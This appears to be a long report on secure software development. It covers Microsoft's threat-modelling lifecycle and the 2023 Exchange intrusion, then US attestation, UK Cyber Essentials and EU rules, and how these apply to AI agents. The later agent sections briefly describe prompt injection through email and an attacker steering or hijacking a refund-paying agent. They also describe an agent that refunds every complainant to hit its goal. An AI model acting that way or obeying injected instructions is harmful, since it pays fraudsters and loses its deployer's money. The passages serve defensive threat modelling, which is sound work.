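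Microsoft decided what deserved a bulletin, how serious it was and which flaws to announce together. It rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively because it had no formal severity scale when that product came out. In 2003 it began releasing fixes monthly, which could have made it easier to combine several flaws in one bulletin. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons also each follow a single product over time, so bulletins might have become rarer anyway once people had found the obvious flaws.

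Windows Server 2003 also shipped with many features switched off. A flaw in a feature that few people run is less serious, so some of the improvement came from reduced exposure rather than better code. Reducing exposure was one of the aims of the process, so this doesn't undermine the case that the process as a whole worked. But it is harder to credit threat modelling in particular, because training, code scanning, new compiler protections and the defaults all changed at about the same time.

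The best outside check comes from the researcher Dan Kaminsky, who fuzzed several versions of Office. Lipner says in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that Kaminsky found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. But fuzzing finds coding mistakes, so the tests provide little evidence about design.

In January 2003, a year after the memo, the Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 systems through a flaw in SQL Server 2000. Microsoft had written that code before its security push and had released a fix six months earlier, so Slammer is weak evidence against the new process. But it showed that a review before release does not protect software that customers have already installed. Redmond Channel Partner noted that Microsoft would support SQL Server 2000 until 2007. Windows Server 2003 was also two years into development when the push began, so its engineers were mostly writing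 threat models for a system that already existed.

Based on the counts, I think Microsoft's products had fewer serious flaws after the company adopted the process. The drop is probably too large for changes in how flaws were counted to explain all of it. But Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was too early for conclusive claims.

### How far other firms copied it

Microsoft made the process freely available, publishing the lifecycle from 2007 and releasing tools for drawing threat models and scanning code. Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*, which relays the company's own account, reports that Adobe and Cisco adopted the lifecycle and that people in more than 150 countries downloaded the guidance over a million times. Lipner also chaired SAFECode, an association of software vendors that share secure development methods.

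Threat modelling spread separately from the rest of the Security Development Lifecycle. Shostack's *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* lists Google, Amazon and the US government among the users of the four questions. It also cites a count of 273 academic papers on threat modelling in 2023 alone, compared with 261 from 2003 to 2016.

Downloads and academic papers don't show that a company has changed its practices. The firms that demonstrably took up the practice are large vendors with their own security staff and a reputation to protect. Most ordinary UK businesses had not assessed their cyber risks in the year before the government's survey. The lifecycle assumes a central team independent of the developers, which the retailer with one support agent does not have. Lipner advised companies starting out to pick the few steps that address problems they have already had. For a small deployer,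 that is more realistic than copying the whole process, though it means waiting until something has gone wrong.

### The 2023 intrusion and the review that followed

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the report of the US government's inquiry into how this happened.

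The hackers had a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to create the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the work led to a large outage, and did not finish the automatic system meant to take over. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business email service accepted it too. When the Board reported, the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

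Other large cloud providers had controls that would have blocked or detected the attack. After a 2009 hacking campaign targeted Google and many others, Google rebuilt its login system so it could check most tokens against a record of those it had issued. The Board linked the 2023 hackers to that campaign, so Microsoft faced a known threat that its competitors had already acted on. This comparison is more convincing than hindsight about a single company.

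The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo. It advised Microsoft's leadership to consider putting new features second until security had substantially improved. It also recommended that every cloud provider base the design of its login systems on a rigorous threat model.

None of this shows that Microsoft's developers had stopped writing threat models. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has studied Windows for two decades, wrote in 2022 that exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than they used to be, although there were more places to look. His comment appeared in Microsoft's own anniversary collection, which is not a neutral source, but it fits the earlier results. Threat modelling seems to have lasted in the work it was designed for, building new versions of software.

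The SDL probably lasted at Microsoft for several reasons. It controlled the release date, which developers cared about. The chief executive had imposed it, and a permanent team ran it and kept revising it as Microsoft moved to faster development and online services. Lipner also tried to keep useless steps out. Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles, so a requirement that took each of them one hour would use about 17 years of working time, and he thought anything that took that much time should make a difference.

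The signing key fell outside that routine. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its keys didn't involve a new product release, so no final review was due. Because the company now ran its software as well as writing it, a decision about daily operations could undo a protection that the designers had relied on. The choice also resembles the way firms misjudge rare losses. Every customer notices an outage immediately, whereas an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it.

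Customers were also in a poor position to complain, because these hackers read email quietly for weeks, whereas everyone could see a worm. The State Department caught them because it had written its own alerts and paid for a premium service with more detailed logs, which few other victims had bought. Without the kind of pressure that followed Code Red, the commercial argument in Gates's memo was much weaker. The Windows specialist Alex Ionescu similarly said in Help Net Security's *From Windows 9x to 11* in 2023 that Microsoft acts in its shareholders' interest, and that a society that wants something else can use laws and fines to get it.

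### Microsoft's response since 2023

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Board's findings in a memo to all staff, which he later published as *Prioritizing security above all else*. CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* reports that he told staff to "Do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority. Gates had given employees much the same instruction 22 years earlier.

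Microsoft added some enforcement by making security part of how it evaluates every employee, according to *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. The Associated Press reported a similar plan in January 2002, to tie engineers' raises and bonuses to the security of their products. Microsoft (2024) also matched its plans to the Board's recommendations and set targets such as checking all login tokens against a stored record and limiting all access to source code by least privilege. Those targets are specific enough for an outsider to ask whether the company has met them.

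Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on security for 11 months. That is about 22 times the labour of the 2002 pause. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim that this is the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft halted development of its main products in 2002 but not this time.

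The newer effort is plainly bigger by hours worked. But as the critic noticed, hours don't measure whether security takes priority over features. When Windows development stopped for two months, everyone could see that it did. A company can add thousands of engineers to security while its product teams ship as fast as before, and the Board's advice was about whether security or new features should come first.

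### Extending the lifecycle to AI and agents

Microsoft had added material on AI and machine learning to the lifecycle by January 2022, because these systems bring new kinds of attack. Its guidance on threat modelling AI, which ranks threats by severity, came later. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that attackers use the most advanced models to find flaws and link them together, while defenders use AI to find and fix flaws faster.

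Parts of the 2004 process suit agents well. A threat model for each component would cover each tool an agent can call. The rule that rarely used features stay off by default is easy to apply by giving agents fewer tools and logins with narrower access. The code-scanning stage is less useful, because an agent can leak data even when its code has no flaw.

Lipner and Howard wanted the final review two to six months before a product was finished, with only minimal changes afterwards, but agents keep changing after launch. Microsoft has already had to adapt its threat modelling to online services that change constantly. Agents would need a review whenever their access changes, as well as at product launch. Otherwise an added tool could escape review, as the old signing key did.

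Some demands from 2002 are also relevant again. In Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), outside experts listed changes by which people could judge whether Gates meant what he wrote. The first was a strict separation of data from code, because Microsoft's email programs automatically ran commands embedded in messages, which let viruses spread. Programmers could fix this by removing the function. An agent that reads email has a similar weakness, but programmers can't remove the function without removing the agent.

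Microsoft also cannot review what its customers build. It can threat model an agent platform, but it does not know that a particular retailer will connect an agent to its refund system. Lipner's team's treatment of sample code in 2002 suggests a partial solution. Deployers copy a vendor's templates and keep its default permissions, much as programmers once copied the samples in Windows. If a vendor threat models its support-agent template and ships it with refunds switched off, a retailer that never writes a threat model still starts with a safer agent. Someone at the retailer then has to decide to turn refunds on.

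## Security as a condition of purchase: US software attestation and UK Cyber Essentials

Microsoft changed how it built software partly because some customers had begun to reconsider buying from it. The US and UK governments, which are very large customers, have both tried to use their purchasing to make suppliers more careful. The US government had software suppliers sign an attestation, a statement that they followed certain secure development practices. The UK government requires suppliers for some of its contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which an outside body issues after checking their answers to a questionnaire.

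### From SolarWinds to a signed form

In 2020, attackers got into US government agencies by hiding malicious code in updates from a software supplier, SolarWinds. President Joe Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to publish guidance on secure development and the White House budget office (OMB) to require agencies to follow it.

NIST's guidance, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022), sorts its practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to flaws found later. Each practice consists of tasks, with optional examples of how to carry them out.

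Three of the framework's design tasks come close to Shostack's four questions. Developers use threat modelling or a similar method to assess the risks to the software. They record how they will respond to each risk and why they allowed any exceptions. A qualified person who did not work on the design, or an automated process, checks that the design deals with those risks. Souppaya and colleagues expected each company to choose the practices that suited its own risks, rather than use the framework as a checklist.

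OMB nevertheless made part of it compulsory. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development* (Young, 2022), issued as memorandum M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following the government's chosen practices. Agencies had 270 days, until 11 June 2023, to collect attestations for critical software. Two days before that deadline, OMB postponed it until three months after approval of a common form for all agencies. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, released the form on 11 March 2024 (*Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, 2024). Attestations for critical software were then due by 8 June 2024, three years after the executive order.

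The Department of Commerce's *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations* (Higgins and Bradley, 2024) required staff to look for an existing attestation and to request one if they found none. If a supplier could neither sign nor offer other documents, staff had to look for a different product. When no alternative existed, they could apply for a waiver. The purchase then stayed on hold until OMB decided, and the department cancelled it if OMB refused. The attestation requirement could therefore block a purchase that staff wanted, just as Microsoft's final security review could block a product. Unlike that review, which examined the product itself, Commerce's procedure had no step for testing the software.

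### What suppliers did and did not sign

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. The signer stated that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently used the listed practices, which fell into four groups:

1. Keep the environments where developers write and build the software separate, monitored and protected by multi-factor authentication.
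2. Make a good-faith effort to manage the security of the company's own code and of components from elsewhere.
3. Keep records of where all that code came from, as far as feasible.
4. Check for vulnerabilities before each release, and run a scheme through which outsiders can report them.

None of the four groups includes threat modelling. An appendix matches each group to tasks in NIST's framework. It lists the independent design review under the fourth group but leaves out the tasks of modelling risks and recording the response to each one. The wording above the signature doesn't mention design, so a supplier could sign truthfully without having done any threat modelling.

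This gap goes back to the executive order. OMB and CISA built the form from particular clauses of the order, and Souppaya and colleagues had matched risk modelling only to a catch-all clause covering every practice in the framework. The form thoroughly covers the process of turning code into a finished product, which the SolarWinds attackers had tampered with, but it is much weaker on products whose design is itself dangerous.

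Steve Lipner, who had run Microsoft's security lifecycle and then headed the vendors' association SAFECode, noticed the same weakness. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only a subset of NIST's practices. It would have been easy to add a sentence on threat modelling, but harder to check whether suppliers meant it.

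### "Unproven and burdensome"

OMB withdrew its software attestation rule on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Russell Vought, OMB's director, wrote that the rule had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it had diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware.

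"Unproven" is a fair description of the rule, but it would also fit most security rules. Agencies had been collecting attestations for critical software for less than 20 months. Vought's two-page memo contains no evidence that the rule had failed, and the former officials who defended it in the press gave no figures showing that it had worked. One industry expert in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* thought the memo inconsistent, because it calls the practices unproven and then links to NIST's framework as an option. That objection is weaker than it looks, because Vought was criticising the collection of signed statements, and someone can doubt the value of those forms while thinking that the practices behind them are sound.

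The evidence on how burdensome the form was is mixed. The government estimated that it took three hours and 20 minutes to complete, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. Lipner did not find it especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already be doing nearly everything on it. But Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that it was still a lot of paperwork for suppliers with many products and versions. Some agencies added questions of their own, and others wanted attestations for products "well past their end of life", which the companies could not give because such products have known flaws.

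The form let a supplier cover the whole company with one signature, so much of the extra work probably came from how agencies used it. But James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security "was the real burden".

If Lewis is right, the signature requirement was working. A company that saw the form as empty paperwork would have signed for its obsolete products too, so the refusals suggest that at least some executives, or their lawyers, checked whether the statement was true before deciding whether to sign. The form could probably have pushed suppliers to write threat models in the same way if it had mentioned them.

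### What US agencies may still ask for

Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, and write assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the common form, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes them as "permitted—but not directed" to obtain attestations. They can also write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

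Under Vought's memo, each agency must also check suppliers' security on the basis of "a comprehensive risk assessment". In principle, this is closer to threat modelling than the form was, because an agency knows which records a product will open and who can send it instructions, and the supplier often doesn't. But the memo sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require agencies to show it to anyone. An agency with strong security staff may do better work than before, but one without them has lost a ready-made minimum standard. Allan Friedman, a former CISA adviser, said the form was meant to help agencies that lacked the resources to design their own approach.

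Suppliers could also end up with more paperwork. If 20 agencies each wrote a different form that took as much time to complete as the old one, a supplier to all of them would spend about 67 hours on forms instead of just over three. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that had praised the withdrawal, urged the White House to guard against this.

In December 2025 NIST published a draft of the framework's version 1.2, which adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST's web page *Secure Software Development Framework*, last updated in April 2026, still listed version 1.1 as final. The page also links to a companion document on AI, which covers how models are developed but not what deployers connect them to.

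### Who gets a Cyber Essentials certificate

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, timely software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire about its systems, a senior person signs it, and an assessor marks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the systems. Both certificates last a year.

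Uptake of Cyber Essentials is growing quickly from a low base. The share of large businesses with a certificate rose from 21% to 35% between DSIT's 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 surveys, and the share of small businesses rose from 5% to 12%. Among all businesses, it rose from 3% to 5%. Only 17% recognised the scheme when Ipsos named it, so lack of awareness alone would keep the total low.

Even 5% may be a little high. DSIT's figures imply about 1.4 million businesses, of which 5% would be about 71,000. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put the actual number of certificates at just over 31,000 in February 2024. Either the number more than doubled in under two years, or some respondents were wrong about having one. (The Record also calculated that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, but it counted more than five million of them, far more than DSIT's survey covers.)

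Companies that DSIT interviewed cited demands from clients and insurers as reasons for getting Cyber Essentials certification. This is direct evidence that buyers' requirements can persuade a company to apply, but there were too few interviews to show how often that happens. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it also made a joint statement with several banks, including Barclays, Lloyds and Santander UK, to promote the certificate in the banks' supply chains.

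DSIT's interviewees also said that recent cyber attacks in the news had made cyber security a higher priority, which could explain part of the jump among large businesses. Most companies' customers still don't ask about cyber security, since few businesses formally review their suppliers' cyber risks.

### Practice or paperwork

In DSIT's survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, almost five times the share with a certificate. For many of the uncertified businesses in that 24%, certification might involve little more than paying someone to confirm what they already do. But a business may report having a control that it applies only partly. It may install updates on its office computers but forget an old laptop in the warehouse, which a detailed questionnaire could well reveal.

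The certificate does not seem to lead companies to assess risk more broadly. While certification among small businesses rose by seven percentage points, the share that had carried out a cyber risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. DSIT describes these falls as a return to the levels of two years earlier, and the companies that stopped assessing risk may not be the ones that got certified. Still, such a large fall in risk assessments would be surprising if certification usually prompted small businesses to do them.

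The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials works comes from insurance claims. In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* quotes her as saying "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security. The figure came from the company that provides the free insurance that comes with the certificate.

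The official evaluation came out on the same day, but it does not appear to have measured claims itself. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites the NCSC's annual review for 2023 for the figure of 80% fewer claims. Of the participating organisations it surveyed, 69% had noticed they were more competitive afterwards, and 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These are the opinions of people who had chosen to get certified, and CyberSmart sells certification.

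Neither insurance figure can prove that the certificate caused the drop, because companies that get certified are probably more careful to begin with. Suppose 1,000 uncertified companies make 100 claims in a year and 1,000 certified ones make eight. The difference is 92 claims, but if the certified companies would have made only 40 without the certificate, it prevented 32. That would still be an 80% reduction, a very good result for five basic controls. If they would have made only ten, the certificate prevented two.

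The bundled insurance may also make certified companies look safer than they are, because a company that gets cover free with its certificate may forget about it or claim on a larger policy with a different insurer. A better test would compare claims from companies that got certified only because a customer insisted with claims from similar companies whose customers did not require certification.

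Clark also said that organisations which require the certificate from third parties have fewer incidents involving those parties. This is the most relevant claim for buyers who hope to use their purchasing power to improve security. But an organisation that insists on certificates probably checks its suppliers in other ways too, so the requirement may explain only part of the difference.

### Self-attestation and certification compared

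| | US attestation form | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier describes | How it develops its software | How it protects its own computers and accounts |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless the agency insisted on an outside assessor or the supplier chose to use one | An assessor marks the answers, and at the Plus level also tests systems |
| What a false statement risks | Prosecution, if it was wilful | The certificate, and a contract or fraud claim in a serious case |
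| What happens when the product or company changes | The attestation covers later versions until the supplier reports that its practices have changed | The company has to renew after a year |
| What a supplier that falls short can do | Explain the gap and submit a plan to close it | Fix the gap and apply again |
| Whether it needs a threat model | No | No |

The US form combined a severe penalty with a small chance of detection. If a supplier would have to spend £200,000 to make its attestation true, and would lose £5m if caught lying, telling the truth costs less only if the chance of being caught is above 4%. Agencies that filed the form without checking it would rarely have caught anyone, although a breach might have led investigators to check whether it was true. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, defended the form because it made it easier to bring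 a claim against a supplier that broke its promises.

An assessor makes detection more likely but adds a cost, which the supplier pays under Cyber Essentials. Anderson's warning about suppliers shopping around for the most lenient evaluator therefore applies, though an assessor has less room to be lenient when checking a fixed list of five controls than when making an open-ended judgement about a design.

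Small suppliers probably cope better with the British scheme, because a company with ten employees can understand and operate all five controls. The American form took only a few hours to fill in, but Lipner's reassurance applied to companies with mature security programmes. A start-up with six developers and no such programme would have had to build one, or submit a plan and hope the agency accepted it.

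### Buying an agent under either scheme

Suppose the retailer buys its support agent from a vendor that has signed the American form, and both companies hold Cyber Essentials. The retailer then has some reason to believe that the vendor's developers log in securely and scan their code, and that both companies install updates promptly. But the retailer still doesn't know whether the agent will pay a refund to someone who forges a customer's address. If the language model comes from a third company, it probably counts as a third-party component, which the form excludes, so the vendor would have promised only a good-faith effort to manage the risks of using it.

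Of the three earlier incidents, the schemes are most relevant to Drift, because the intruder first got into the account where Salesloft kept its code, and the US attestation form covers logins and monitoring for development systems. Replit could have truthfully signed that its own engineers worked in separate environments, even though its customers' agents had direct access to live databases. The form would not have covered OpenClaw, because software that anyone can get for free was exempt. Cyber Essentials might have helped an employer with OpenClaw, because limits on user access can stop staff from installing programs, but only on computers that the employer controls.

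Neither scheme deals well with an agent that changes after the sale. If a vendor adds a tool that edits customers' contact details, the vendor's attestation remains valid because its development practices haven't changed. Commerce's procedure covered new purchase requests but generally not modifications to existing ones. A vendor could therefore have switched on an agent in a product the department already used, as happened to some of the Australian organisations, without anyone having to review the product again.

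A buyer can fill much of this gap in the contract, and NIST's framework has suitable wording. The retailer could ask a senior person at the vendor to sign a document containing a dated threat model of the agent as sold, a list of every tool and permission, and a promise to give notice before adding more. The retailer would still have to write its own threat model for the connection to its refund system, which the vendor has never seen.

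Such a demand could change a vendor's decision even if the vendor expects no other benefit from meeting it. In the earlier example, a company declined a review because it would cost £80,000 more than it saved. The company would do the review if it were required for a contract that brought in more than £80,000 in profit. A retailer with a single support agent may not be able to offer a contract that large, but a government department or a large bank can. Leiserson points out that other customers would gain too, because most of the software the government buys is the same software that companies buy.

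The vendor might respond with the same generic document it sends every customer. Neither a signature nor an assessor's fixed list of questions would reveal that. Someone at the retailer would have to read the threat model and ask about a specific case, such as what the agent does when someone requests a refund from a forged email address.

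## Rules and purchase terms that now apply to AI agents

A small retailer can rarely make a vendor hand over a threat model, so it matters whether any government already requires one. Cyber security agencies in five countries advise organisations to write threat models. From the end of 2027, EU law will require something similar from many software makers, and US departments are drafting terms for their own suppliers.

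### Advice from six agencies

Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. The NSA (2026), a US intelligence agency, announced it on 30 April, and CISA (2026) followed on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for organisations that use agents and companies that build or sell them, and it sorts the risks into five groups.

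| Risk | What the agencies mean by it | How it could affect the retailer's support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | The team lends it a support manager's login |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up | The agent can still open an account after the customer's login has expired |
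| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker steers it | Told to resolve complaints quickly, it refunds everyone who complains |
| Structural | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents and tools | A stock agent wrongly records a return, and the support agent pays for it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why the agent acted | The log shows a refund but not the email that led to it |

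One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the retailer's agent. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over that component. The agent keeps relying on old permission checks, and the organisation has not separated its agents, so the attacker also reaches those that handle billing and refunds. A data flow diagram would show the danger only if someone updated it when the organisation added the component.

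The agencies recommend "realistic threat modelling" when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, using current lists of risks from MITRE and the software security non-profit OWASP. They also want developers to use threat models to choose test scenarios. They admit that the existing lists focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents, so they also suggest methods from safety engineering, which examine how people and components interact instead of looking for a fault in each part.

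CISA's announcement lists "comprehensive threat modeling" among the main recommendations, but in the guidance itself it is one of more than 100 recommended practices. In their conclusion, the agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight essential, and mention threat models only as something to keep assessing agents against. Threat modelling should come early because it helps show which of the other practices are needed, but a retailer with time for only five practices could easily miss that.

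The agencies advise starting an agent on low-risk tasks with little access, then widening both as the results justify it. The retailer's agent might first draft replies for staff, then pay refunds of up to £20, and only later pay the full £200. This advice supports running a limited pilot, but not before threat modelling, which the agencies place in the planning stage.

Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The retailer could apply this by holding every refund for a day so that staff can cancel a suspicious batch before any money moves, though honest customers would also wait a day longer. A delay works less well for email replies, because customers expect them quickly and nobody can recall one once it is sent. Staff should therefore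 continue approving emails after they stop approving refunds.

The agencies are less consistent about which tasks suit agents. They write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out an agent that opens customer records and pays out money. But they also describe controls for "high stakes actions", including approval by both a person and several agents. A company that has already decided to automate refunds can use the second piece of advice to justify ignoring the first.

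There is no penalty for ignoring any of this guidance, so it does not change the firm's share of the loss or the cost of delay in the earlier calculation. It can still help teams that underestimate the risk, and it saves them from compiling their own list of threats.

### A legal duty to assess risk before sale

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), requires manufacturers of digital products to assess each product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance (Article 13(2)). Article 13(3) requires the assessment to be written and to cover the product's intended purpose, its foreseeable uses, and conditions such as the systems around it or the assets it needs to protect. The manufacturer must also explain which of the Act's security requirements apply and how the product meets them.

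These paragraphs cover much of what Shostack's first three questions do, though they don't mention threat modelling. A manufacturer could hardly complete the assessment properly without working out what an attacker might do. The Act therefore fills the main gap in the withdrawn US attestation form.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act also limits a vendor's freedom to accept a risk. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance on the Act that the European Commission adopted on 27 July 2026. Manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security the law requires, regardless of their risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the design, remove a function or narrow the product's purpose. In an ordinary threat model, a company like Replit could record a shared database as an accepted risk and carry on, but a manufacturer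 covered by the Act would have to show that the remaining risk met the legal standard.

Prompt injection makes that standard hard to apply. The Act's first detailed requirement is that products, where applicable, go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but prompt injection has no complete fix. If every agent open to it failed this requirement, vendors could not sell any agent that reads email. However, the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A vendor whose agent issues refunds could argue that an injected instruction achieves nothing when ordinary code checks every refund. That argument is plausible, but it is harder to make for an agent that can send free text to strangers.

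Technical standards may eventually settle such questions. Once the EU formally cites a standard for the Act, a product that follows it is presumed to comply. In July 2026 none had been cited, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law. The same site's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports a plan to give those drafting the standards two more months.

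### Fines and dates

A manufacturer that breaks Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €600 million. Authorities must take the company's size and the gravity of the breach into account, so most fines will probably be well below the maximum. They can also order a product off the market if its maker persistently fails to complete the required documents.

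Even a small chance of a fine could change the decision in the earlier example, where a firm skipped a review that would cost it £80,000 more than it saved. If the fine were £5m, anything above a 1.6% chance of paying it would outweigh the £80,000. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, which makes detection less likely, but they must keep the technical file for at least ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The authorities can also run coordinated checks and buy products under a false identity. A vendor that never wrote an assessment would struggle to hide that after a serious incident.

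None of this applies yet to the assessment itself. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that will check certain products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Act, including the duty to assess risk before sale |

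In December 2026, a manufacturer whose agent falls under the Act must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the agent. But the manufacturer has until December 2027 to assess how attackers could exploit it.

Products already on the market by 11 December 2027 are exempt from the duty to assess risk unless the manufacturer later makes a "substantial modification". Further downloads of the same version don't count as a new product, so a vendor could release an agent in November 2027 and skip the assessment until it substantially modified the agent. Agents change often, so the exemption should be short-lived for many of them. Even then, according to Orrick, the manufacturer would not have to make the whole of an older product comply.

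For newer products, the rule on modifications suits agents unusually well. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an update may count as a substantial modification if it materially changes how data flows, or adds an interface outsiders can reach, in a way the original assessment did not foresee. A vendor that lets its support agent edit customers' contact details has changed the data flows in this way and would probably have to treat the result as a new product. Manufacturers must also keep their risk assessments up to date after smaller changes.

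A separate reform in 2026 amended the AI Act but did not change these dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that stand-alone high-risk AI systems now have until 2 December 2027 to meet most of the Act's requirements. Another part of the reform, in effect since 2 August 2026, aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026). The AI Act does put some duties on deployers of high-risk systems. These include systems used for hiring and credit scoring, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

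### Installed agents and hosted agents

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends largely on where it runs. An agent that the customer downloads and installs is a product under the Act, and so is a browser extension. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers and is only opened in the customer's web browser usually isn't covered. The Commission, quoted by Lewis Silkin, says that software "merely accessed by the user" is not a product on that basis alone.

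The Act also covers hosted software that supports a product. For example, if a desktop agent cannot work without its vendor's own servers, the Act covers the processing on those servers too. But it excludes cloud services that someone else designed and runs independently of the manufacturer. If a desktop agent sends its text to another company's language model, the Act would therefore probably cover the agent but not the model service, although the agent's maker would still have to consider the risk of relying on that service.

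Another EU law, NIS2, covers vendors of hosted agents if they are cloud providers of medium size or above, and requires them to manage cyber risk across their organisation. It is weaker than the Cyber Resilience Act as a way to get agents threat modelled, because a provider can have a good security programme for its own network without writing an assessment of each agent before selling it.

The systems in all three incidents described earlier would probably have escaped the Act, had it applied in full at the time:

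- Replit's agent ran on the company's servers, and customers who used it through a browser had no installed product. (A phone app that depended on the same servers could bring them into scope.)
- Drift was a hosted service that put a chat window on its customers' websites, and the Act generally excludes websites.
- OpenClaw did run on users' own computers, but it was free. The Act covers free, open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, for example by using it to sell another service.

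The Act exempts volunteers who give software away because they might stop if they risked a fine of €15 million, and it exempts hosted services because they already had their own law. But many companies now buy agents as hosted services, so the Act covers fewer agents than its broad wording suggests.

Most deployers are outside the Act simply because they don't supply software to anyone. The European Union defines a manufacturer as someone who develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A company that builds an agent for its own staff doesn't market it, so it doesn't meet that definition.

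But a deployer can become a manufacturer without intending to. Suppose the retailer offers customers a free phone app with a support chat, answered by an agent its own developers built. The app counts as a product even though it is free, because the retailer supplies it as part of its business. The agent is probably covered too, since the chat would not work without it. If the same agent answers emails instead, the Act does not apply, even though the agent has the same tools and could pay the same fraudulent refunds.

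### What US government buyers may ask for

Since withdrawing the attestation rule, the US government has been working on purchase terms specifically for AI. On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for US agencies, released a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), meant for all its contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would have required contractors to report security incidents to CISA within 72 hours and allowed GSA to test their systems, according to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*. GSA then extended the comment period to 3 April and put off adding the clause to its main purchasing schedule, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported.

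On 17 June GSA proposed a revised clause on protecting government data in language models. It will bind contractors only if GSA finalises it. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the clause's requirements on data protection, intellectual property and ethical development. These are weaker than a threat model, because an agent could keep every record confidential and still pay a refund to the wrong person.

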